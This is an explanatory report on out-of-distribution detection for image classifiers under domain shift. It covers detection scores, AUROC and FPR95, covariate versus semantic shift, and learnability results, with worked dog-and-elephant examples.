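# Out-of-distribution detection when training and test data come from different domains

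## The detection task, its scores and the two kinds of shift

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that a machine-learning model should not handle because its training did not cover them. In image classification, where much of the research takes place, this usually means recognising images that belong to none of the classes the model learned. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) set out the first standard tasks and a simple baseline method. Open set recognition has much the same goal, and the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) treats the two as one problem with different benchmarking conventions.

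An ordinary classifier cannot decline to answer. Take a neural network whose developers trained it on photographs of dogs and elephants and nothing else. For an image $x$ the network computes a long list of numbers $h(x)$, the features, and from these one number per known class, the logit $f_c(x)$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

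The sum in the softmax covers only the known classes, so the probabilities of "dog" and "elephant" add up to 1 whatever the image shows. If a photograph of a house produces logits of 3 and 0, the classifier outputs "dog" with a probability of 95%. The exponential makes this worse by turning modest gaps between logits into large gaps between probabilities. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted digit had an average probability of 91%.

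A detector adds a score $S(x)$ and a threshold $\lambda$ to the classifier. In this report, a higher score always means a more familiar input. The system accepts the classifier's answer if $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and rejects the input otherwise. What follows a rejection depends on the application. Yang and colleagues describe a self-driving car that returns control to the driver, and Hendrycks and Gimpel describe a diagnostic model that should pass difficult cases to a person. Developers usually choose $\lambda$ so that the system accepts a high share of known-class inputs, typically 95%. This requires no examples of new classes, but at 95% the system wrongly rejects about one known-class input in twenty.

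### Four families of score

All the scores below are post-hoc, meaning they work on an existing classifier without retraining it. This is a large part of their appeal, since retraining a production system can be too expensive to justify.

**Maximum softmax probability.** The baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel is the probability of the winning class:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c p_c(x)$$

The score can be useful for detection without being an accurate measure of confidence. It only has to be lower, as a rule, for new classes than for known ones. The 91% in the noise result is still low if real digits mostly get 99%.

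**Energy.** Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. An image with logits 9 and 2 and an image with logits 4 and −3 both come out at 99.9% for the leading class, although the network responded much more strongly to one of them. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall size of the logits. They define the energy $E(x)$ as the negative logarithm of the softmax denominator and use its negative as the score:

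$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x) = \log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)}$$

For the two invented images this gives 9.0 and 4.0. Liu and colleagues report a real pair from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 picture and a photographed house number had maximum softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, while their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. The link between the two scores is exact:

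$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c f_c(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

Familiar inputs tend to have both a large top logit and a large energy score, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

Liu and colleagues also argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of training inputs, which would make the score a rough stand-in for how probable an input is. Training tends to do this but does not guarantee it, because adding the same amount to all of an image's logits changes its energy without changing its class probabilities or the training loss. The case for the energy score therefore rests on how it performs. Both scores are still used as baselines. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant diseases, starts with maximum softmax probability and then replaces it with energy on the same trained network.

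**Distance to the training features.** Instead of reading the classifier's output, one can ask whether the features of a new image lie near those of the training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, model the features of each known class as a Gaussian cloud. They compute the mean $\mu_c$ of every class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how widely the features spread in each direction around their class mean. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

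$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance rescales each direction by its usual spread. A deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance in a direction with variance 4, but 16 in a direction with variance 0.25. A small deviation can therefore make an image look out-of-distribution if training images rarely deviate in that direction.

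Real features need not form Gaussian clouds. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test for normality on theirs, and the features failed it. Their alternative makes no assumption about shape. It scales every feature vector to length 1, giving $z(x) = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training vector $z_{(k)}$:

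$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

Sun and colleagues used $k=50$ for CIFAR-10. Without the scaling, nearest-neighbour distance on the features of a standard classifier did poorly.

**Residual from the training subspace.** A network may have hundreds of features and only two logits, so many changes in the features leave the logits untouched. An odd image can hide in those directions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, built a score that looks there as well. It takes three steps:

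1. Find the principal subspace, the limited set of directions that holds most of the variation in the training features. (They first move the origin of the feature space so that the constant terms in the logits drop out.) The part of $h(x)$ that sticks out of this subspace is the residual $r(x)$.
2. Multiply the length of the residual by a constant $\alpha$, which brings it to the scale of the logits. The constant is the average largest logit on a sample of training images divided by their average residual length.
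3. Treat the result as the logit of an extra, "virtual" class, and compute that class's softmax probability. A high probability marks the image as unfamiliar.

With the sign turned round, this ranks images exactly as the following expression does:

$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)} - \alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert$$

So ViM is the energy score minus a penalty for features that point where training features do not.

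The families of scores differ in what they require from training. Maximum softmax probability and energy need only the classifier. The Mahalanobis score also needs stored class means and a covariance matrix, the nearest-neighbour score needs the feature vectors of the training images, and ViM needs the subspace and $\alpha$. These last three scores treat an image as familiar when it is close to a stored description of the training images. With all five scores, the decision also depends on which known-class images the developers used to set the threshold.

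### AUROC and FPR95

Papers usually report two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen known-class input scores higher than a randomly chosen new-class input. Random scoring gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95 (the false positive rate at 95% acceptance) is the share of new-class inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class inputs, so lower is better.

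Suppose the dog-and-elephant classifier, with some detector attached, receives ten photographs. The scores are invented:

| Photographs | Scores |
|---|---|
| Dogs and elephants (6) | 9.1, 8.4, 7.9, 7.2, 6.5, 4.8 |
| Houses (4) | 7.5, 5.6, 4.1, 2.3 |

There are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one animal and one house. The house at 7.5 scores below three animals, the house at 5.6 below five, and the houses at 4.1 and 2.3 below all six. So 3 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 20 pairs are correctly ordered, and the AUROC is 20/24, or 83%. For FPR95, accepting at least 95% of six animals means accepting all six, so the threshold has to drop to 4.8. Two of the four houses (7.5 and 5.6) score above it, so FPR95 is 50%.

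Removing the animal that scored 4.8, perhaps a badly lit elephant, raises the AUROC to 18/20, or 90%, and halves FPR95 to 25%. FPR95 changes more because it depends heavily on the least familiar-looking known inputs, which determine the threshold, while the AUROC averages over all pairs. Neither measure depends on the scale of the scores, so the digit classifier that gave noise an average score of 91% could still reach an AUROC of 90% at telling noise from digits. The two measures also don't reflect how rare new classes are in actual use. Where new classes are very rare, most rejected inputs will be ordinary ones even if the detector has a good AUROC, so Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported a measure based on precision.

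On real data, the ranking of the scores changes from one test set to the next. Sun and colleagues compared several scores on a single network trained on CIFAR-10, with new classes from five other image collections: house numbers (SVHN), scenes (LSUN, iSUN and Places365) and textures. The figures are FPR95 in percent.

| Score | SVHN | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Places365 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
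| Maximum softmax probability | 59.7 | 45.2 | 54.6 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 57.7 |
| Energy | 54.4 | 10.2 | 27.5 | 55.2 | 42.8 | 38.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 9.2 | 67.7 | 6.0 | 23.2 | 83.5 | 37.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 28.0 | 18.5 | 24.7 | 26.7 | 47.8 | 29.2 |

Nearest neighbour has the best average of the four, though it doesn't come first in any column. Its average is best because it never fails badly, whereas the Mahalanobis score ranges from 6% to 83.5%. A user who tested only on SVHN and iSUN would reach a very different conclusion about which score to deploy.

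ViM combines the residual with the logits because the residual alone performs unevenly across datasets. Wang and colleagues observed that it did well on textures but worse on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs where fine differences between classes matter and the logits are more useful. On a network trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the combined score averaged an AUROC of 90.9% over four test sets, compared with 86.6% for the best competing score.

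### Domain, covariate shift and semantic shift

A domain is the set of conditions under which inputs are produced and which affect their appearance without determining their class. Photographs and sketches, for example, belong to different domains, as do scans from different hospitals' scanners. All ten images in the toy example were photographs. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) mention lighting, image resolution and background as things that vary between domains. The labelled training data come from one or more source domains. The test domain is the one the system encounters in use.

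Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Semantic OOD Detection in Unseen Domains*, illustrate the combined problem with PACS, a dataset that contains the same classes as photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Dogs and elephants are their known classes, houses and people are the new ones, and sketches are the domain excluded from training. This section uses a simpler version, in which the classifier has learned from photographs of dogs and elephants and then also receives sketches and houses.

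Write $X$ for the input and $Y$ for its class, with $P_{\text{tr}}$ and $P_{\text{te}}$ for the distributions in training and in use. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between input and class alone:

$$P_{\text{te}}(X) \neq P_{\text{tr}}(X), \qquad P_{\text{te}}(Y \mid X) = P_{\text{tr}}(Y \mid X)$$

A sketch of a dog fits this. Sketches did not occur in training, so the distribution of inputs has changed, but whoever labelled the photographs would call the sketch a dog too. (Strictly, the training data contain no sketches from which to estimate $P_{\text{tr}}(Y \mid X)$. The equation expresses the idea that one labelling rule covers both domains.)

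Semantic shift is the appearance of a class that training did not contain:

$$P_{\text{te}}(Y = y) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ P_{\text{tr}}(Y = y) = 0 \quad \text{for some class } y$$

Here $y$ is "house". Yang and colleagues write the condition more loosely, as $P_{\text{te}}(Y) \neq P_{\text{tr}}(Y)$, and add in words that the new labels must not overlap with the old. Without this requirement, a test set with more elephants than the training set would qualify. Tamang and colleagues instead define semantic shift as a change in $P(Y \mid X)$. Researchers also disagree about which of these changes a detector should flag. New classes change $P(X)$ too, because the training set had no photographs of houses. Both kinds of shift therefore change the distribution of inputs, so a change in that distribution is not enough to tell them apart.

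Crossing the two distinctions gives four cases:

| | Known class (dog, elephant) | New class (house) |
|---|---|---|
| **Source domain (photographs)** | Photograph of a dog. No shift. Accept and classify. | Photograph of a house. Semantic shift. Reject. |
| **New domain (sketches)** | Sketch of a dog. Covariate shift. Accept and classify. | Sketch of a house. Both shifts. Reject. |

The desired action depends only on the column, so "in-distribution" (ID) here means an input of a known class and "OOD" an input of a new class, whatever the domain. Sketches of dogs are covariate-shifted ID (csID), and sketches of houses are covariate-shifted OOD (csOOD). Wang, Zhao and colleagues note that both output-based and feature-based detectors rely on the assumption that training and test data share a domain (the same-domain assumption), which leaves the csID cell empty. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark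 of nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K, includes csID inputs in a separate test, full-spectrum detection, where detectors should accept them.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Benchmarks also classify new-class inputs as near-OOD if they closely resemble the training data and far-OOD if they hardly resemble it at all. For a classifier trained on dogs and elephants, a photograph of a wolf is near-OOD and a page of printed text is far-OOD.

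The resemblance can be in meaning or in style, and the usual groupings mix the two. The original *OpenOOD* (2022) benchmark calls a dataset "near" if it has only semantic shift and "far" if it also has an obvious change of domain. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which are both small photographs of other things, and the far sets include textures, handwritten digits and house numbers. For MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the near sets include FashionMNIST, which has pictures of clothing. A shoe and a 7 differ in meaning, but their images share a background style. By the same rule, a photograph of a house would be near-OOD for the dog-and-elephant classifier, and a sketch of a house would be far-OOD.

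Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, measure distance from the training set instead of relying on such judgements. They pass every dataset through CLIP, a model that places images and text in one common feature space, compute several distances from the training set, and use a clustering algorithm to sort the datasets into near, middle and far groups. A dataset's group therefore depends on the training set. SVHN's house numbers fall in the middle group for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and in the far group for one trained on TinyImageNet. The best-performing scores also changed with distance. On convolutional networks, scores that use the geometry of the features became more competitive as the distance increased, while on fine-tuned vision transformers, a newer type of image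 network, residual and reconstruction scores mostly performed best.

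## What the same-domain assumption grants

A detector for dogs and elephants learns what these animals look like in its training photographs. The same-domain assumption is that they will look the same in use. Formally, the distribution of inputs within each known class does not change between training and test:

$$P_{\text{te}}(X \mid Y = y) = P_{\text{tr}}(X \mid Y = y) \quad \text{for every known class } y$$

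The equation doesn't constrain new classes, so they may come from any domain. It also lets the proportions of the known classes change, so a test set with nine elephants to every dog can satisfy it even if the training set had equal numbers. But it is stricter than the everyday sense of "same domain" about variation within a known class. If the training dogs were mostly terriers and the test dogs are mostly greyhounds, the distribution within "dog" has changed and the equation no longer holds, even if one photographer took all the pictures with one camera.

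Most papers build the assumption into their definition of the problem without comment. Wang, Zhao and colleagues state it and add that real applications often violate it. In *Your Data Is Not Perfect*, Fang, Easwaran and colleagues (2024) combine it with the assumption that every class has the same size, and call the pair the "single-domain class-balanced assumption". They consider both conditions unrealistic. Their notation conflates the two, labelling the equation above "class-balanced" although it contains no class sizes.

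The same-domain assumption failed at a Michigan hospital early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Birds of an Odd Feather* (Wald and Saria, 2023) recounts that the hospital had to switch off a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening complication, because it raised too many false alerts. COVID-19 patients were a new group, but the rest of the patient population was changing too. At first only people with urgent needs came to hospital, and patients with planned surgery returned later.

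Standard benchmarks are built so that the equation holds for known classes. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Sun and colleagues, for example, only the new classes came from other datasets. Good results on such a benchmark are therefore evidence only of how detectors perform when the same-domain assumption holds.

Users of detectors rely on the same-domain assumption to conclude that a threshold keeps its acceptance rate, that an unfamiliar input is evidence of a new class, and that data can settle whether an input is known or new.

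### The acceptance rate of a threshold

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022) note in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* that earlier research controlled only the false alarm rate, the share of known-class inputs that a threshold wrongly rejects. Under the same-domain assumption, a rate set on training-domain data carries over to the test data. The score depends only on the input, so if the inputs within a class keep their distribution, the scores do too.

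The overall acceptance rate still depends on class proportions. Suppose the threshold accepts 99% of dogs and 91% of elephants, which averages 95% when the two are equally common. If elephants make up 90% of the known-class inputs, the rate drops to 91.8%, even if both animals look the same as before. So guaranteeing the overall rate also requires stable class proportions or a separate check for each class.

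A change of domain can do much more damage. Suppose known-class scores follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and new-class scores one with mean 0 and the same spread. A threshold of 0.355 lies 1.645 standard deviations below the known-class mean and therefore rejects 5% of known-class inputs. Now let the new domain lower every score by 1, with the threshold left where it was:

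| | Source domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, known classes | 2 | 1 |
| Mean score, new classes | 0 | −1 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Known-class inputs rejected | 5% | 26% |
| New-class inputs accepted | 36% | 9% |

The AUROC stays the same because lowering every score by 1 does not change which input of a pair scores higher. But the system now rejects five times as many known-class inputs, though it also accepts fewer new-class inputs. FPR95 also fails to show the problem if evaluators compute it on the new domain, because the threshold then moves to −0.645 and FPR95 is again 36%.

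A developer who has some labelled known-class inputs from the new domain can make the same correction. Unlabelled inputs are harder to use. If one test input in ten belongs to a new class, the change of domain raises the overall rejection rate from 11% to 32%. But the rate would rise just as much if the scores had not changed and the share of new-class inputs had grown from 10% to 47%, so the developer can't tell from the rejection rate alone which of these happened.

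*Subject Information Extraction for Novelty Detection with Domain Shifts* (2025) includes a simple test of this kind, in which the digit 0 is the known class and the digits 1 to 9, on seen or unseen backgrounds, are the new classes. The test zeros have a green background that never appeared in training. According to the paper, classical methods often mistake known inputs with new backgrounds for new classes. Real shifts may also lower some scores more than others. If known-class scores fall further than new-class scores, the ranking gets worse, and changing the threshold cannot fix it.

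### Unfamiliarity as evidence of a new class

Under the same-domain assumption, an unusual group of test inputs gives a lower bound on the fraction of test inputs that belong to new classes. Suppose a region of the input space contains at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of each known class in training. Then at most $\varepsilon$ of the known-class inputs can fall there at test time too. If a fraction $f$ of all test inputs falls in the region, at least $f - \varepsilon$ of all test inputs must belong to new classes. With $\varepsilon$ at 1% and $f$ at 30%, that is at least 29%, even if the proportions of the known classes, dogs and elephants, have changed.

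Without the assumption, the calculation fails at its second step because the region may be full of sketches of dogs. The inputs are as unfamiliar as before, but their unfamiliarity no longer sets a lower limit on the number of new-class inputs.

The threshold example shows the weaker, statistical form of the same problem. In the source domain, the detector rejects 64% of new-class inputs and 5% of known-class inputs, so it is about thirteen times as likely to reject a new-class input as a known-class one. In the new domain, it rejects 91% and 26%, and the ratio drops to 3.5. If one input in ten belongs to a new class, the share of rejections that are correct falls from 59% to 28%, although the AUROC is still 0.92.

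### Two worlds with the same inputs

Studying the new domain more closely can repair both failures only up to a point. Suppose 70% of the test inputs look familiar and the detector handles them perfectly. The other 30% form an unlabelled cluster unlike anything in training. The cluster could be dogs in an unfamiliar style, or it could be a new class. The training data and test inputs are the same in both cases, so the detector must behave the same way.

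Say it rejects a share $r$ of the cluster. In the world where the cluster is a known class, it errs on $r$ of the cluster. In the world where the cluster is a new class, it errs on $1-r$. Its worst case is therefore

$$\max(r,\, 1-r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

of the cluster, or at least 0.15 of all test inputs. Tossing a coin for each input achieves this minimum. A million more unlabelled inputs would describe the cluster more precisely, but they would not give it a name.

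Anyone can recognise a sketch of a dog because people know a great deal about how drawings relate to animals. A classifier trained only on labelled photographs lacks that knowledge. With microscope slides from a different hospital, even a person might need further information to decide whether an unfamiliar appearance comes from a different way of preparing the tissue or from a tumour type that was missing from the training data.

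Wald and Saria prove a formal version of this. They construct two problems with the same test data, an equal mixture of two distributions, $Q$ and $D$, which some rule can separate perfectly. In the first problem $Q$ is the known class and $D$ the new one, and in the second the roles are swapped. A learner receives the same data in both, and any rule with error $e$ in the first has error $1-e$ in the second. So every learning algorithm has an expected error of at least one half on at least one of the two problems, even though a perfect rule exists.

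The proof makes no use of how the training distribution relates to $Q$ and $D$. It even covers the bizarre case where the known class has moved elsewhere and the new class looks exactly like the old training data. The result is thus about what data can guarantee without any assumptions, and it leaves open how often such ambiguity occurs. A method that claims to do better must deny at least one of these premises:

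- The detector sees nothing that differs between the two worlds. A few labels from the cluster would be enough to refute this. A network that had already learned from captioned drawings might also carry the missing information.
- Both worlds are possible. The same-domain assumption rules out the world in which a known class has moved. Other assumptions can rule out a world too, if they say how known classes may change or what new classes look like.
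- The worst case is what matters. If there is a 90% chance that the cluster is a known class, accepting all of it gives an expected error of 3% of all inputs. But the 90% has to come from outside the data.
- Both errors are equally bad. If accepting a new-class input costs nine times as much as rejecting a known-class one, then rejecting the whole cluster limits the worst-case cost to 1 per input instead of 9. This can justify a cautious decision while the nature of the cluster remains unknown.

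Wang, Zhao and colleagues reject the second premise. They assume that a model $G$ can turn an image from one domain into its counterpart in another, such as a photograph of a dog into a sketch of the same dog. They also assume that the classifier's features have the same distribution for the image and its counterpart. If this holds, sketches of familiar kinds of dogs lie among dog photographs in feature space, and the unfamiliar cluster disappears. Their training method, SODIUM, aims to produce such features.

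But the assumption covers only the known classes. Features that don't distinguish photographs from sketches might also fail to distinguish a sketch of a house from a sketch of a dog. And nobody can check whether the features are invariant in a domain without data from that domain.

### Guarantees when the known classes stay the same

Learning theory studies when detection is possible at all. Much of this work keeps the same-domain assumption and still contains negative results. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2021) give one of the more optimistic answers in *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning*. Their learner receives $n$ labelled examples of the known classes, whose distribution stays the same in the test data, and no examples of new classes. They show that under certain assumptions its error approaches the best achievable at a rate close to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the same order as in ordinary classification.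 One assumption is that the available rules are rich enough to separate known from new inputs without error.

The proof's construction adds artificial inputs across the input space and labels as "unknown" those that fall where the known classes have no probability. This is sensible under the same-domain assumption. But if dogs can also appear as sketches, the "unknown" region contains sketched dogs, and the learner is trained to reject them.

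Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved several impossibility theorems. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), covers both classification error and AUROC. The setting is again one where known classes do not shift and the learner sees only known-class examples. Let $S$ be a training sample of size $n$, $A(S)$ the rule that algorithm $A$ produces from it, and $R_D(h)$ the average loss of a rule $h$ on a test distribution $D$ that mixes known and new classes. Detection is learnable with a set of rules $\mathcal{H}$ if some algorithm satisfies

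$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

with one and the same sequence $\epsilon(n)$ for every $D$ under consideration.

If $D$ can be any mixture, detection is not learnable with any set of rules that differ in what they reject, because known and new classes can overlap. Suppose known-class inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and new-class inputs between 0.8 and 1.8, so that a fifth of each lies in the overlap. If new-class inputs make up 10% of the test data, the best rule accepts the overlap and errs on 2% of inputs. If they make up 90%, accepting the overlap gives an error of 18%, while the best rule rejects it and errs on 2%. The training data contain no new-class inputs, so the learner cannot infer their share of the test data and therefore which rule to choose.

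The same-domain assumption is enough to identify an input as new if no known class could have produced it. If both a known and a new class could have produced it, we must also assume something about the new class. Wald and Saria mention one such condition from earlier work, irreducibility, which requires that the new-class distribution not contain the known-class distribution as one of its components. Otherwise, we cannot tell from the data how common the new class is.

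Fang, Li and colleagues next suppose that known and new classes never overlap. Detection can still be unlearnable if the rules are not flexible enough. A new class might occupy any part of the input space outside the known classes, so a good rule has to accept the known classes and nothing else, whatever shape they have. Finite VC dimension, a limit on how complicated a set of rules can be, normally makes ordinary classification learnable, but it can prevent detection from being learned when there are infinitely many possible inputs.

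For fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that helps little in practice, because the number of possible 32 by 32 pixel colour images with 256 levels per channel has about 7,400 digits. Fang, Li and colleagues also show that, for a single known class and finitely many inputs, under mild conditions, the set of rules must contain every possible way of accepting and rejecting inputs for detection to be learnable, except perhaps rejecting them all.

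Fang, Li and colleagues give a more hopeful result for the case where only finitely many known-class distributions can occur, which they consider realistic because developers work with a finite number of datasets. If the input space is also bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. The condition requires that, for each known-class distribution, a single rule is close to optimal both on the known classes and on every new class that might accompany them. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Their example of a favourable case is images whose new classes differ clearly from the known ones in both meaning and style. The difference in style helps only because the known classes keep the same style in training and testing.

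How discouraging the negative theorems are depends partly on the definition of learning. A uniform guarantee, such as the one above, sets a single sample size that is enough for every case it covers, while a non-uniform guarantee lets the sample size depend on the case. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find that several negative results become positive under the non-uniform definition. The definition that Fang, Lu and colleagues used in 2021 also lets the sample size depend on the distribution, and it permits a small leftover error, which helps explain why their result was more optimistic. Neither change overcomes the two-world argument, where no amount of unlabelled data is enough.

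### Guarantees when the known classes may shift

Results that allow for a shift usually give the learner unlabelled inputs from the test domain, a setting called open-set domain adaptation. According to Fang, Lu and colleagues, the first error bound for this setting, from 2020, needed test samples during training. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, call the typical problem in this field ill-posed. They argue that methods rely on guesswork without assumptions about how the known classes shift and how the new class relates to them.

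Their own solution keeps the same-domain equation and lets only the proportions of the classes change. The aim is to recover those proportions, including that of the new class, after which one can compute the probability of each class for any input. Garg and colleagues assume perfect knowledge of the labelled source distribution and of the unlabelled test distribution, and ask when these determine the answer. They prove that there must be a region of inputs that the new class never enters and in which no known class's distribution is a weighted sum of the others. This is necessary but not sufficient. Either of two stronger conditions is enough:

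- Strong positivity: inside a region that the new class never enters, each known class has some inputs that no other known class produces.
- Separability: the region without new-class inputs covers everything the known classes can produce, and no known class's distribution is a weighted sum of the others.

To see how strong positivity works, suppose a trunk is visible in 80% of elephant photographs and a dog's muzzle in 50% of dog photographs, and neither ever appears in photographs of anything else. In the unlabelled test set, 24% of the images show a trunk and 20% show a muzzle. Elephants must then make up 0.24/0.8 = 30% of the test set and dogs 0.20/0.5 = 40%, which leaves 30% for the new class.

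This calculation assumes that elephants look the same in both domains. If the new photographer crops more tightly and a trunk is visible in only 40% of elephant photographs, the same 24% means that elephants make up 60% of the test set. Dogs are the other 40%, and there is no new class. Under either explanation, 56% of the images show neither a trunk nor a muzzle, so a detector that uses only these two features cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

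In *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025) prove more generally that strong positivity no longer guarantees better-than-chance performance once the known classes can change in ways other than their proportions. For every algorithm, there are distributions that satisfy strong positivity and that a perfect rule could separate, but on which the algorithm's expected error is at least one half.

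They instead require that a perfect rule for separating new from known inputs exist among the available rules, and that the known classes shift only within the support of the training distribution, the set of inputs to which it gives some probability. The mix of subtypes can change freely, so greyhounds may replace terriers if the training data contained both. These conditions are weaker than the same-domain assumption, but given unlimited data they are enough to identify the new class by the same inference, that a cluster in a region with no training probability cannot be a known class.

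With limited data, it also matters how rare the relevant inputs were in training. Here the earlier paper by Wald and Saria is useful. Let $\pi$ be the share of test inputs that belong to the new class, $\rho$ the share of all test inputs that a rule rejects, and $\varphi$ the share of known-class test inputs that it rejects. The wrongly rejected known-class inputs make up $(1-\pi)\varphi$ of the test set. The wrongly accepted new-class inputs make up $\pi - \rho + (1-\pi)\varphi$. Adding the two gives

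$$\text{error} = \pi - \rho + 2(1-\pi)\varphi$$

We can count $\rho$, and $\pi$ is the same for every rule, but we cannot measure $\varphi$ without labels from the new domain. Wald and Saria therefore make the "Scarcity-of-Unicorns" assumption that inputs which were rare in training remain fairly rare among the shifted known classes. The assumption requires that, for every available rule that rejects at most a share $\beta$ of the training inputs, twice the difference between its rejection rates on the training inputs and on the known-class test inputs is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$.

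The learner then looks for the rule that rejects as many test inputs as possible while rejecting at most $\beta$ of the training inputs. With high probability, its error exceeds that of the best available rule by no more than

$$4\varepsilon_{\text{shift}} + 2(\beta - \beta^*) + \text{terms that shrink with more data}$$

where $\beta^*$ is the share of training inputs that the best rule rejects. More data cannot remove the first term. In the two-world example, if the cluster is a known class, a rule that rejects it rejects none of the training inputs and 30% of the known-class test inputs. Then $\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$ is at least 0.6 and the first term at least 2.4, while an error rate can never exceed 1. So the guarantee becomes empty in exactly the case where it would have to settle the argument.

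Estimating $\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$ directly would require known-class inputs from the new domain. Wald and Saria suggest using data from another hospital where no new patient group seems to have appeared. This still assumes that the shift in the test hospital is no larger than the shift in the comparison hospital.

Chaudhari and colleagues also compare the constrained rule with an ordinary classifier trained to tell source data from test data, using a simplified model with more parameters than training examples and a single known class. Under the conditions of their theorem, the constrained rule has an AUROC above 0.9 with high probability, while the ordinary classifier falls below 0.5. The conditions are narrow. If the source and test sets are equally large, the new class must make up less than 1/512 of the test data, or about 0.2%. The centres of the original and the shifted known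 class also lie at least 32 standard deviations apart, measured along the line between them. Their supports overlap, but the overlap would never be visible in a dataset of realistic size.

The support condition fails for photographs and sketches, at least at the level of pixels, because pencil drawings have practically no probability under a distribution of photographs. Garg and colleagues point out that popular domain-adaptation benchmarks violate such overlap conditions and rely on an intuitive idea that classes mean the same thing across domains. The condition could still hold for a network's features if sketches of dogs fall among photographs of dogs in feature space. Wang, Zhao and colleagues have to assume that this happens in an unseen domain.

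## What should count as out of distribution

In the examples so far, it was obvious that a sketch of a dog belonged to a known class and that a house did not. In harder cases, the image alone is not enough to decide.

A photo library would file a photograph of a toy elephant under "elephant", but a wildlife survey would not count it. The toy is a known class in an unfamiliar form for the library and a new class for the survey. If neither organisation had pictures of toys when it labelled its training set, the two could have used identical photographs and labels, so the training data would not reflect this difference.

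Whether a change counts as a covariate shift or a new class depends on the classifier's labels. If the only dogs in the training data are terriers, a greyhound is a covariate shift for a classifier of dogs and elephants, but a new class for a classifier of breeds. If the labels are "photograph" and "sketch", domain and class swap roles, and a change of subject is only a covariate shift. A sketch of a house then belongs to a known class, even if the training sketches showed only animals, while a cartoon of a dog belongs to a new class.

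### How training labels limit detection

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, discuss the sketch and the unseen breed and argue that the training labels should decide such cases. They start with a linear classifier and assume that the inputs of each class $i$ form a Gaussian cloud around a mean $\mu_i$, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The semantic difference space consists of the directions in which the class means differ:

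$$\mathcal{S} = \text{span}\{\mu_1-\mu_2,\; \ldots,\; \mu_{k-1}-\mu_k\}$$

The covariate space consists of all directions perpendicular to the semantic space. Long and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about training, the trained classifier's outputs do not depend on the covariate space. If the means of two groups of inputs differ only in that space, the classifier's outputs have the same distribution for both groups.

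Suppose a classifier receives three measurements: trunk length, number of wheels and colour saturation. Dogs average (0, 0, 5) and elephants (4, 0, 5), so the semantic difference space contains only trunk length. The classifier then gives a toy elephant on wheels at (4, 4, 5) and a pencil drawing of an elephant at (4, 0, 0) the same outputs as an ordinary elephant. Ignoring wheels and colour in this way suits the photo library but not the wildlife survey.

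Long and colleagues tested the result on simulated data with four known classes. They placed a new class 5.7 standard deviations away from a known one, but only in covariate directions. Maximum softmax probability, energy and a gradient-based score each had an AUROC of about 50%. Moving the new class by 2 standard deviations within the semantic difference space raised the AUROC to between 73% and 80%.

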